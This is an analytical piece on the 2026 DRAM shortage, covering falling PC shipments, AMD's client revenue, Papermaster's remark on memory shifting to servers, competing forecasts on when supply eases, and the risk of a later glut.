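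PC makers can profit from the shortage. In September, TechSpot's *PC shipments are falling, but manufacturers are making more money* (2026) reported that they were earning more from fewer, pricier machines. A maker with enough memory for only some of its planned laptops will put it in the ones that earn the most, so cheap models can disappear even when people are still willing to buy them.

The shortage affected even Apple, one of the world's largest electronics buyers. By early August, deliveries of some versions of the MacBook Air, its best-selling laptop, had slipped to late August or beyond September, according to DIGITIMES's *記憶體荒延燒MacBook Air缺貨 揭開全球PC市場困境* (2026). Apple's back-to-school advertising also carried an unusual note that supply depended on availability. DIGITIMES blames AI data centres' rush for memory. These delays don't hurt AMD directly, because Apple designs its own processors,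 but smaller PC makers that use AMD's chips have less bargaining power than Apple.

### How far shipments have fallen

PC makers shipped 62.7 million machines in the third quarter of 2026, 20.1% fewer than a year earlier, according to IDC's *PC Market Woes Continue* (2026). Demand fell less than shipments did, because PC makers and shops had stocked up earlier in the year before prices rose, and shops spent the third quarter selling that stock. In the second quarter, shipments had fallen by only 3.8%. Shipments for the two quarters combined were about 12% below the same period of 2025, which is a better guide to the underlying decline.

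IDC also blames logistical disruption and a weakening economy, so memory doesn't explain all of the fall. It expected that worried shops might offer promotions to clear their stock, so a buyer could find a discounted PC while the contract price of memory was still rising. But IDC did not expect PC prices to be anywhere near their level of a year before.

In its December forecast, IDC was gloomier than before.

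| Year | PC shipments | Change from the year before |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 255 million | −13.9% |
| 2027 | 227 million | −11.2% |

The 2027 figure would be the lowest since 2005. A 13.9% fall to 255 million implies that PC makers shipped about 296 million PCs in 2025, so shipments would fall by nearly a quarter in two years.

IDC's forecast for 2026 implies a very weak fourth quarter. It puts shipments 41 million PCs below 2025, and the declines in the second and third quarters add up to only about 18 million. Shipments did not fall in the first quarter, so the fourth quarter would have to be at least 22 million lower than a year earlier, compared with a drop of about 16 million in the third. This assumes that IDC counts the same kinds of machine in its forecast as in its quarterly figures.

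### AMD's PC revenue

AMD's PC processor business, which it calls "client", had revenue of about $2.95 billion in the third quarter, up 7% from a year earlier, helped by laptop processors (Blackwood, 2026, *AMD reports third-quarter revenue of $13.4 billion, up 45% Y-Y*). That was 22% of AMD's revenue, down from about 30% a year before, because data centre sales grew much faster.

AMD reports a combined profit figure for its client business and its gaming business, which sells graphics processors and chips for game consoles. Gaming revenue fell by about 40% to $773 million. Compared with a year earlier, the two businesses' combined revenue fell by 8% and their operating profit fell by a third, to $573 million.

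AMD's client revenue grew while worldwide PC shipments fell by a fifth. Its client revenue per PC shipped worldwide rose to about $47, from about $35 a year earlier. Part of the increase came from market share. Tom's Hardware's *Desktop CPU shipments crater 20% amid high component costs* reports that AMD gained a record share of the shrinking desktop market. AMD had also raised its prices, and PC makers' move to expensive machines probably helped it sell higher-priced processors.

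Timing may also have made the result look better. AMD sells most of its PC processors to computer makers, so its revenue can hold up for a while after shops start selling fewer PCs. If PC makers end up with too many processors, they cut their next orders. On the results call of 3 November, Su said that PC sales to final customers had slowed late in the quarter as memory and other parts became more expensive. Kovar reports that AMD was therefore matching its deliveries to those sales to stop unsold stock from building up.

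### What AMD expects for PCs

AMD has become more pessimistic about PCs over the year. In February, Su expected the market to shrink only slightly in 2026. In August, she said that prices had "weighed on" consumer demand but was still optimistic about the client business (Roach, 2026, *AMD doubles data center revenue year over year*). By November, she was planning for PC shipments to fall by "a double-digit percentage" in 2027, in line with IDC's later forecast of 11.2%.

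Su still expects AMD to do better than the market by selling new Ryzen processors and winning more business customers. She said consumers were likely to be more sensitive to higher prices. A company that needs laptops for new employees will usually pay an extra $60 each, while a household with a working PC can wait a year. The strategy is plausible, but Intel and the PC makers have the same reason to pursue business customers.

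AMD can earn less even when the customer still buys a PC. If memory costs $100 more, someone with $1,000 to spend on desktop parts may choose a cheaper processor to stay within budget. PC makers face the same choice when they design a laptop to sell at a fixed price.

The revenue AMD could lose to a weak PC market is small compared with the growth it expects. At the third-quarter rate, client revenue is about $11.8 billion a year. If it fell by 11.2%, in line with IDC's forecast for shipments, AMD would lose about $1.3 billion. AMD's forecast for 2027 implies a rise of about $42 billion in total revenue. Even with a weak PC market, AMD's $17 billion forecast for the fourth quarter of 2026 would put it ahead of Intel for the first time, according to Tom's Hardware's *AMD expects to outsell Intel in Q4 for the first time*.

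### Papermaster's remark

Papermaster made the remark at a UBS investor conference, and Roach reported it on 2 December. TechPowerUp's *AMD CTO Calls Weaker PC Demand Good News for Server Memory Supply* quotes it at length. Papermaster first said that AMD remained "very committed to the client market" and pointed to the 7% growth. He then said that the memory crisis would shrink the market across all products. AMD was forecasting a decline from one quarter to the next, and fewer units in 2027. He added that this "is going to free up more memory for server", given "the fungibility that we have".

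Su had given investors much the same forecast a month earlier. PC enthusiasts objected to Papermaster presenting the decline as useful. Allan (2026), in *'Corporate leadership is completely detached from the reality of consumers'*, reported that gamers were unhappy, and thought Papermaster could have put the point more thoughtfully during a consumer price crisis. TechPowerUp found AMD's messages mixed, and compared Papermaster's remark with a blunter argument by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that home PCs waste scarce DRAM.

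Some of the anger predates the remark. In November, TechRadar's *'AMD was a lot of people's last hope'* reported a similar reaction when Su called AMD a "data center first" company. AMD then tried to win gamers back on social media, which made Papermaster's timing worse.

Weak PC demand is partly good news for AMD, though Papermaster never says so in the quotation, and TechPowerUp's headline goes a little beyond his words. At a trade ratio of three, the HBM4 in one Helios rack displaces the memory of about 5,800 PCs. TechSpot puts AMD's share of x86 processors, the type in most Windows PCs, above 30%. If AMD supplied the processors for 30% of all PCs shipped in the third quarter, it earned roughly $160 for each one. On those figures, the 5,800 PCs would bring AMD about $280,000, compared with a price of about $3 million for the rack. If AMD supplied the processors for all of those PCs, it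 would still earn only about $0.9 million. Some of the $3 million goes to other companies, but AMD still has a strong financial reason to prefer that the memory go to servers.

### How far memory can move from PCs to servers

Papermaster did not explain what he meant by fungibility. TechPowerUp takes it to mean AMD's ability to shift its own supply between PC and server products. AMD can do that with processors because its PC and server chips both use manufacturing capacity at TSMC. It has much less control over the DDR5 that goes into most PCs. Memory makers decide how much to sell to each industry, and companies that make both PCs and servers, such as Dell and Lenovo, may be able to shift some of the memory they buy between the two.

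A memory maker can often use the same DDR5 die in a PC module or a server module, but it can't switch after building the module. Server modules have extra chips and a different connection, so a PC module won't work in an AMD server. Many thin laptops use a separate, low-power kind of DRAM. Nvidia's newest server processors use similar memory, while AMD's Venice uses DDR5, so some of the memory diverted from laptops would suit Nvidia, AMD's main rival, better.

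Shifting production to HBM is harder still, because a maker has to start new wafers for it. Fewer PC sales in early 2027 could therefore help server DDR5 customers within weeks or months, but would take longer to increase the supply of HBM4.

IDC forecasts that PC makers will ship 28 million fewer machines in 2027 than in 2026. At 16 GB each, those machines would have used about 450 million gigabytes of DRAM. If all of it were DDR5 and went to servers, it would be enough for the server memory in about 24,000 Helios racks, at least twice as many as AMD's customers plan to install in 2027. If memory makers used the same wafer capacity for HBM4, and each gigabyte of HBM4 took three times as much capacity as DDR5, they could supply about 4,800 racks, at best about half the planned number. AMD would get only part of either amount, because Nvidia and the cloud companies want the same memory.

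The saving could also be much smaller, because the average PC will probably have more memory if PC makers drop their cheap models. If the average rises from 16 GB to 18 GB, 227 million PCs in 2027 would need as much DRAM as 255 million did in 2026, and the fall in shipments would not free any DRAM. If makers instead cut the memory in each machine to keep prices down, the saving would be larger than 450 million gigabytes.

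Papermaster's remark also partly reverses cause and effect. PC sales are falling largely because server customers have already outbid PC makers for memory. Much of the memory those unsold PCs would have used has therefore gone to servers already, or will go there under agreements that memory makers have signed, so it isn't extra supply for AMD's customers. If households and companies instead put off buying PCs because of a weaker economy, that would free up memory that server customers had not yet claimed.

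## Will the shortage last? Forecasts that agree and disagree with Su

Su gave no date in Taipei for the end of the memory shortage. Most people who did expected it to last at least through 2027, and several expected it to worsen first. The main dissenter was Jason Chen, chairman of the Taiwanese PC maker Acer, who said in September that ordinary PC memory was not short at all. In late November, forecasters still expected DRAM prices to rise, but far more slowly than in the spring.

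### The case for a long shortage

Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, made the bluntest forecast. At an AI conference in Santa Clara on 15 September, he said that memory capacity was very limited, that some projects were already running late, and that the shortage would get worse in 2027, according to *립부 탄 인텔 CEO "내년 메모리 품귀 더 심해진다"* (황, 2026). *Intel CEO warns of 2027 memory crunch and tighter CPU supply* (Fan, 2026) gives a milder version, that 2027 "could be worse". Tan also said that makers of cheap and mid-priced phones and laptops were finding it especially hard to get memory, according to *英特尔CEO陈立武：内存短缺还会继续恶化* (IT之家, 2026).

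Tan said prices had risen fivefold, sixfold or sevenfold, without naming a product or a starting date. Counterpoint's figures imply that the average gigabyte of DRAM cost about 4.5 times as much in the third quarter as a year earlier. Fivefold is therefore a fair description of the overall market, and sevenfold probably applies only to some products.

Intel sells processors, not memory, so Tan gains nothing from high memory prices, though he can use the shortage to explain weak PC sales. On 29 October he told investors that supply shortages had led to "softness in PC demand", as Martin (2026) reports in *Intel’s CEO Is ‘Disappointed’ It Couldn’t Meet ‘Strong’ CPU Demand*. Tan had earlier mentioned 2028 as a possible end date. According to the headline of TechRadar's *Can the RAM crisis get any worse?*, he predicts another two to three years of shortage.

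David McAfee, who manages AMD's client channel business, said in June that DDR5 prices would need about two years to return to normal, which points to mid-2028, according to DIGITIMES's *消費端DDR5價漲達5倍 超微估漲勢持續至2028年* (2026). In PC Gamer's *The thing that gives me hope*, he based his optimism on the "enormous amount of capacity" that memory makers were building, which he expected to take effect from late 2027 into 2028. He also asked whether even that would be enough for AI. McAfee sells to gamers who are putting off new PCs, so he has a reason to offer them hope, although predicting a two-year wait is unlikely to help sales.

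IDC's Soo Kyoum Kim argued on 22 June that memory was "no longer a cyclical commodity". He said demand used to follow the seasons and upgrade cycles of consumer electronics, whereas AI demand accumulates because each new service adds to the memory that existing services still need. He expected shortages in key segments beyond 2027, but IDC concedes in the same article that the conditions behind the price rises "won't hold indefinitely". The argument is weakest on timing, because a cloud company that needs more memory every year may still stop ordering for six months if it has bought too much.

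Memory makers have the most to gain from talk of a long shortage, but they also know their own production plans best. SK hynix's chief executive, Kwak Noh-jung, called 2027 the "worst year" and expected the shortage to last until at least 2030 (Roach, 2026, *SK Hynix says 2027 will be the 'worst year' for memory shortage*). He said this in July, on the day the company listed on Nasdaq, when a forecast of high prices was particularly useful. The makers' autumn guidance was that most of Micron's 2027 output was already committed and that new Samsung investment would add little even in 2028. This guidance is more persuasive because it rests on contracts and construction plans.

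Module makers, which buy memory chips and sell finished modules, gave similar warnings. In September, Han reported, citing Gerry Chen of Team Group, that the imbalance would worsen in 2027 as memory makers signed more long-term agreements (2026, *Memory makers tighten supply as DRAM price rally extends into 2027*). In October, industry sources expected DRAM supply from the leading makers to shrink by 30–50% for two to three quarters (Han, 2026, *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%*). That figure probably covers only what the makers will sell to buyers without long-term agreements, such as module makers, since a cut that large in total output would have sent prices soaring.

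### The case for earlier relief

Acer's Chen said on 19 September that supplies of ordinary DDR5 and of DDR4, the previous generation, were ample, and that DDR4 prices were already falling. Only parts for the newest and most expensive PCs were short, he said, and Acer sells few of those PCs. He described a confused market in which some sellers quoted high prices while others rushed to sell cheaply. The fullest account of his remarks is 數位時代's *記憶體真的缺貨？陳俊聖* (2026).

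Chen expected component prices to ease by mid-2027 because Chinese makers were increasing output and new factories would be opening. A factory takes 18 months to two years from groundbreaking to production, so those started when the shortage began in late 2025 should be producing by about then. Acer still planned to raise its PC prices by 5–20% in the fourth quarter, and Chen hoped they would stop rising around the middle of 2027 and fall by the end of that year.

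He also expected the memory Acer holds to cost it less in 2027 than in 2026, according to 上報's *記憶體真的缺貨？宏碁董座曝市場真相* (2026). For that to happen, prices would have to fall, not just stop rising, because Acer values its parts at a moving average of what it paid. If it holds 100 modules bought at $60 and buys 100 more at $120, its average cost is $90, and that average falls only if Acer can buy new modules for less than $90.

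Acer's inventory had reached a record by June, DIGITIMES reported, and in early September Chen said the company had built up cheap stock in advance, according to 三立新聞網. A buyer with full warehouses feels a shortage less than its rivals do. It can also bargain harder if suppliers believe the market is turning, and Lee (2026) reports in *Chinese memory supply is disruptive to pricing, Acer's Jason Chen says* that Chen complained some of their price increases were hard to justify. But falling prices would also reduce the value of Acer's inventory, so his forecast wasn't entirely self-serving.

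The chairman of Phison, a Taiwanese company that sells memory products, retorted that only Acer was not suffering, NOWnews reported. Phison benefits when customers worry about supply, but the prices mostly support him. DDR4 prices rose 24% in three months, according to TechRadar's October article, and bulk DDR5 prices rose every month until at least early November. Chen may have seen individual dealers selling off stock, but a general surplus would have stopped those increases. A financial commentator quoted in 三立新聞網's *宏碁陳俊聖吐「記憶體沒很缺」！專家警告1事* said DDR5 was still tight, but calling it a shortage of all memory was too simple.

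On 5 August, the chairman of the Taiwanese module maker Transcend expected shortages and price rises until the end of 2027, and said suppliers had warned him that 2027 could be tighter than 2026 (DIGITIMES, 2026, *創見束崇萬再獲台灣企業領袖100強 記憶體缺貨漲價延續2027年底*). By November he expected prices to level off in the short term, according to DIGITIMES's *記憶體價格高原期？*. Module makers profit when the chips they hold become more expensive, so his later forecast deserves some weight. He did not predict plentiful supply, though, and prices can stay flat at a level that many buyers cannot afford.

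### Which forecasts conflict

Some of these people were talking about different products or different years.

| Forecaster | Date in 2026 | Memory | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| McAfee, AMD | June | DDR5 for consumers | Normal prices around mid-2028 |
| Kim, IDC | June | Key segments, including HBM | Shortage beyond 2027 |
| Kwak, SK hynix | July | Memory in general | Worst in 2027, short until at least 2030 |
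| Tan, Intel | September | Memory in general | Worse in 2027 |
| Chen, Acer | September | Ordinary PC memory | Ample already, cheaper from mid-2027 |
| Transcend's chairman | November | Memory in general | Flat prices in the short term |

Chen did not dispute that HBM was scarce, so he and Kwak could both be right about the products they know best. But Chen and McAfee clearly disagree, because both were forecasting PC memory and their dates are about a year apart. Chen also disagrees with Tan about cheap laptops in 2027. Chen's statement that ordinary DDR5 was ample is hard to reconcile with Su's remark 17 days later that memory was "overall supply-constrained".

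### Why chip shares fell in August

Investors also had doubts. American-listed chip shares fell by a third in August and began to recover only in the second half of September. According to MarketWatch, shares in Samsung and SK hynix were still about 30% below their July peaks on 7 October.

Shares in makers of older kinds of memory had begun to slip before August. TechNews' *結構性缺口仍支撐市場價格上揚，大摩不悲觀記憶體股價回落* (2026) lists three worries from a Morgan Stanley report: the memory cycle was turning, cloud companies were running short of free cash, and sellers in China were unloading memory. The bank itself was not pessimistic, because prices of DDR4 and older flash memory were still rising.

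The worry about cash has some support in TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026). In August, TrendForce forecast that large cloud companies' capital spending would grow by 98% in 2026 and 50% in 2027, and that DRAM and flash would take 47% of it in 2026 and 68% in 2027. If these companies spent $100 in 2025, they would spend $198 in 2026 and $297 in 2027. After paying for memory, they would have $105 left in 2026 but only $95 in 2027. Their spending on memory would more than double from 2026 to 2027, while their spending on everything else, including buildings, power equipment and the rest of each server, would fall by about 9%. It is hard to see how they could use all that memory. Either they will buy less of it than TrendForce expected, or prices will rise less.

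Contract prices for memory were rising in August, so the fall in shares does not show that memory was plentiful then. Share prices also depend on profits expected several years ahead.

### What prices show

TrendForce's figures for contract prices show a sharp slowdown.

| Quarter | Memory covered | Change from the previous quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Second, 2026 | Server DRAM | +53–58% |
| Third, 2026 (forecast) | All DRAM | +13–18% |
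| Fourth, 2026 (forecast) | DRAM other than HBM | +10–15% |
| First, 2027 (forecast) | General-purpose DRAM | +5–10% |
| Second, 2027 (forecast) | General-purpose DRAM | +3–8% |
| Third and fourth, 2027 (forecast) | General-purpose DRAM | 0–5% each |

The second-quarter figure comes from 理財周刊's *記憶體太貴逼AI業者省著用！* (2026), the third-quarter figure from TechNews' *3Q26 記憶體價格持續受 AI server 需求支撐* (2026), and the fourth-quarter figure from Evertiq's *AI keeps memory prices climbing in Q4 as consumer demand weakens* (2026). TrendForce gave its 2027 forecasts in Seoul on 18 November, according to EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026). The products differ slightly between rows, but not enough to explain the slowdown.

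On this path, DRAM would cost 8–31% more at the end of 2027 than at the end of 2026. That contradicts Chen's forecast of cheaper memory but fits the plateau Transcend predicts reasonably well, especially in the second half of the year. Counterpoint also expects prices to stabilise around the middle of 2027.

PC memory may become scarcer even as price increases shrink. 蘇 (2026) reports in *記憶體漲價潮再起 DRAM、NAND第4季同步上漲* that memory makers are delivering the volumes they agreed for 2026 but moving production to server memory, so the supply for PCs may fall in 2027. PC makers are therefore buying actively in the fourth quarter, which may also help explain why prices kept rising while PC sales fell.

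Server memory is still in short supply. Makers are producing a larger share of the smaller server modules that customers want, but they lack the components and the packaging and testing capacity to meet all of the demand. Long-term agreements are keeping some server prices from rising as fast as the market, so a slower rise in the average contract price partly reflects those agreements and does not prove that supply has improved.

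TrendForce expects HBM4 to sell for $3 to $5.50 per gigabit in 2027. At those prices, a 36-gigabyte (288-gigabit) stack would cost about $860 to $1,580. The HBM4 in a Helios rack would cost $0.75 million to $1.37 million, or 25–46% of the price of a $3 million rack. The wide range suggests that the price depends heavily on the customer and the contract.

### Stocks and the first order cuts

Memory makers' inventories were at historic lows in early September, according to TrendForce data in 理財周刊. Many of their customers held much more. DIGITIMES's *PC品牌成也AI、困也AI* describes other PC brands besides Acer struggling to clear unsold stock late in the year. Customers with a lot of stock can cut their orders well before the number of computers in use falls.

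권 (2026) reports in *삼성·SK, 내년 낸드값 하락 전망…D램 상승 폭도 줄어* that some Chinese cloud companies began cutting their 2027 server DRAM orders early in the fourth quarter, except for volumes covered by long-term agreements. North American companies quickly took the DRAM instead. The Chinese companies also cut orders for flash drives because they couldn't get enough accelerators and already had stock, but North American orders did not make up for those cuts.

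TrendForce lowered its 2027 forecasts for both DRAM and flash in late November. It still expects DRAM revenue to grow by 69% to $1.15 trillion, largely because prices will start 2027 much higher than they started 2026. It expects flash revenue to grow by 29%, but now forecasts that contract prices will slip by up to 5% in the first quarter of 2027 and that the decline will spread to all flash products from the second. In July it had expected flash supply to loosen only in the second half of the year, according to 第一财经's *集邦咨询：2027年下半年NAND Flash供给将趋向宽松* (2026). On 2 October it was still forecasting a 15–20% price rise for the fourth quarter. Memory forecasts can evidently go out of date within two months, and DRAM has so far avoided a similar decline because other buyers were waiting.

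High prices are also leading AI companies to use less memory. The Chinese AI company DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash on 10 September, and 理財周刊 reports that it needs a quarter as much HBM as the previous version because it compresses the record of each conversation. If every developer matched that saving, AI use would have to quadruple to keep HBM demand from falling. Use could well grow that much, especially if the saving makes AI cheaper, but it would take time.

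### When new factories will add memory

Most of the large projects with public dates will start too late to help AMD keep its promise for 2027.

| Maker | Project | Expected timing |
|---|---|---|
| Micron | Tongluo, Taiwan | No meaningful shipments before 2028 |
| Micron | Second factory in Idaho | Operating by the end of 2028 |
| SK hynix | HBM plants in Cheongju, South Korea, and Indiana | Operating by late 2028 |
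| Samsung | Extra investment in 2027 | Little added output even in 2028 |
| Chinese makers | Planned expansion | Mostly within two years of November 2026 |

The dates for Tongluo and the SK hynix plants are from PC Gamer, and the Chinese timing is from EconoTimes. TrendForce expects new DRAM capacity to arrive mostly in the second half of 2027 and to produce useful volumes in 2028, according to DoNews' *DRAM供给持续紧张，NAND将于2027下半年趋宽松* (2026). That article is a machine-written summary, but its dates agree with the makers' own. These dates support McAfee's forecast and suggest that Chen's is six months to a year too early. Chen allows only 18 months to two years for a factory, but the second Idaho factory will take more than two years.

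The same summary puts the DRAM shortfall at only 1–2% in 2026, though TrendForce expects it to widen. A small shortfall can cause very large price increases when buyers cannot do without memory, but a modest amount of new supply could also close it. China's CXMT has 9% of DRAM revenue, so a 30% increase in its output would add about 2.7% to the world's supply by value, more than the 2026 shortfall.

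Kye Kyung-hyun, a former Samsung executive, expects a surge of Chinese memory in the second half of 2027 to help supply return to normal. PC makers would benefit first. But Samsung, SK hynix and Micron could respond by moving more of their wafers to server memory. Suppose Chinese makers supply 15% of PC memory and the big three supply the rest. If the big three then cut their PC supply by 10%, the Chinese makers would have to raise theirs by 57% to keep the total unchanged. Chen counts the Chinese increase but says little about how much the other makers will withdraw.

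### How earlier booms turned into gluts

Past memory booms ended because all the makers expanded in response to the same high prices. Suppose customers want 106 units and the industry can make 100. Each of three makers builds a factory for another 5 units, hoping to win the extra business, and once all three open, the industry can make 115. If customers then need 112 units but take 7 from their own stocks, they order only 105, and about 9% of output goes unsold. The makers keep their factories running anyway, because most of the cost is in buildings and machines they have already paid for, and prices collapse.

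Cloud companies drove a boom in 2017 and 2018, then paused to use up what they had bought, and prices fell sharply in 2019. During the pandemic, people bought computers to work from home. Demand dropped in 2022, and by 2023 Samsung's chip business, SK hynix and Micron were all losing billions of dollars. McAfee told PC Gamer that memory makers earn billions when demand exceeds supply and "lose billions of dollars" when it doesn't.

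Those losses help explain why supply is so short now. At the end of 2025, Samsung and SK hynix still preferred to "minimise the risk" of oversupply. Some smaller makers of older kinds of memory are worried about the next fall in prices. DIGITIMES reported that GigaDevice, a Chinese company, warned its investors in July that prices were at historic highs and could drop considerably. The chairman of Taiwan's Winbond has urged restraint on prices and profits.

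### Whether long-term agreements change the pattern

Long-term agreements are the best reason to think the next downturn will be milder for memory makers. The Chinese cloud companies' cuts were a first, small test of these agreements, and the companies left their contracted volumes unchanged.

However, the agreements concentrate any fall in demand among buyers who don't have them. If agreements cover 60 of every 100 units and total demand drops by 10 units, buyers without agreements want 30 units instead of 40, a fall of 25%. The price they pay would probably fall much faster than the average price. PC makers and shops without agreements could then buy memory more cheaply than the cloud companies that signed them.

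The agreements may also make a later glut larger, because guaranteed sales encourage every maker to build. The new factories should reach volume production from 2028, and many of Micron's agreements end in 2030. If AI demand has slowed by then, the makers will have more capacity than in any earlier cycle and will have to negotiate new contracts in a falling market. Micron's deposits cover only about a fifth of the minimum revenue it can enforce, so if market prices fell far below the contract price, a customer could threaten to walk away before its agreement expires, and a maker that wanted its next order might agree to cut the price.
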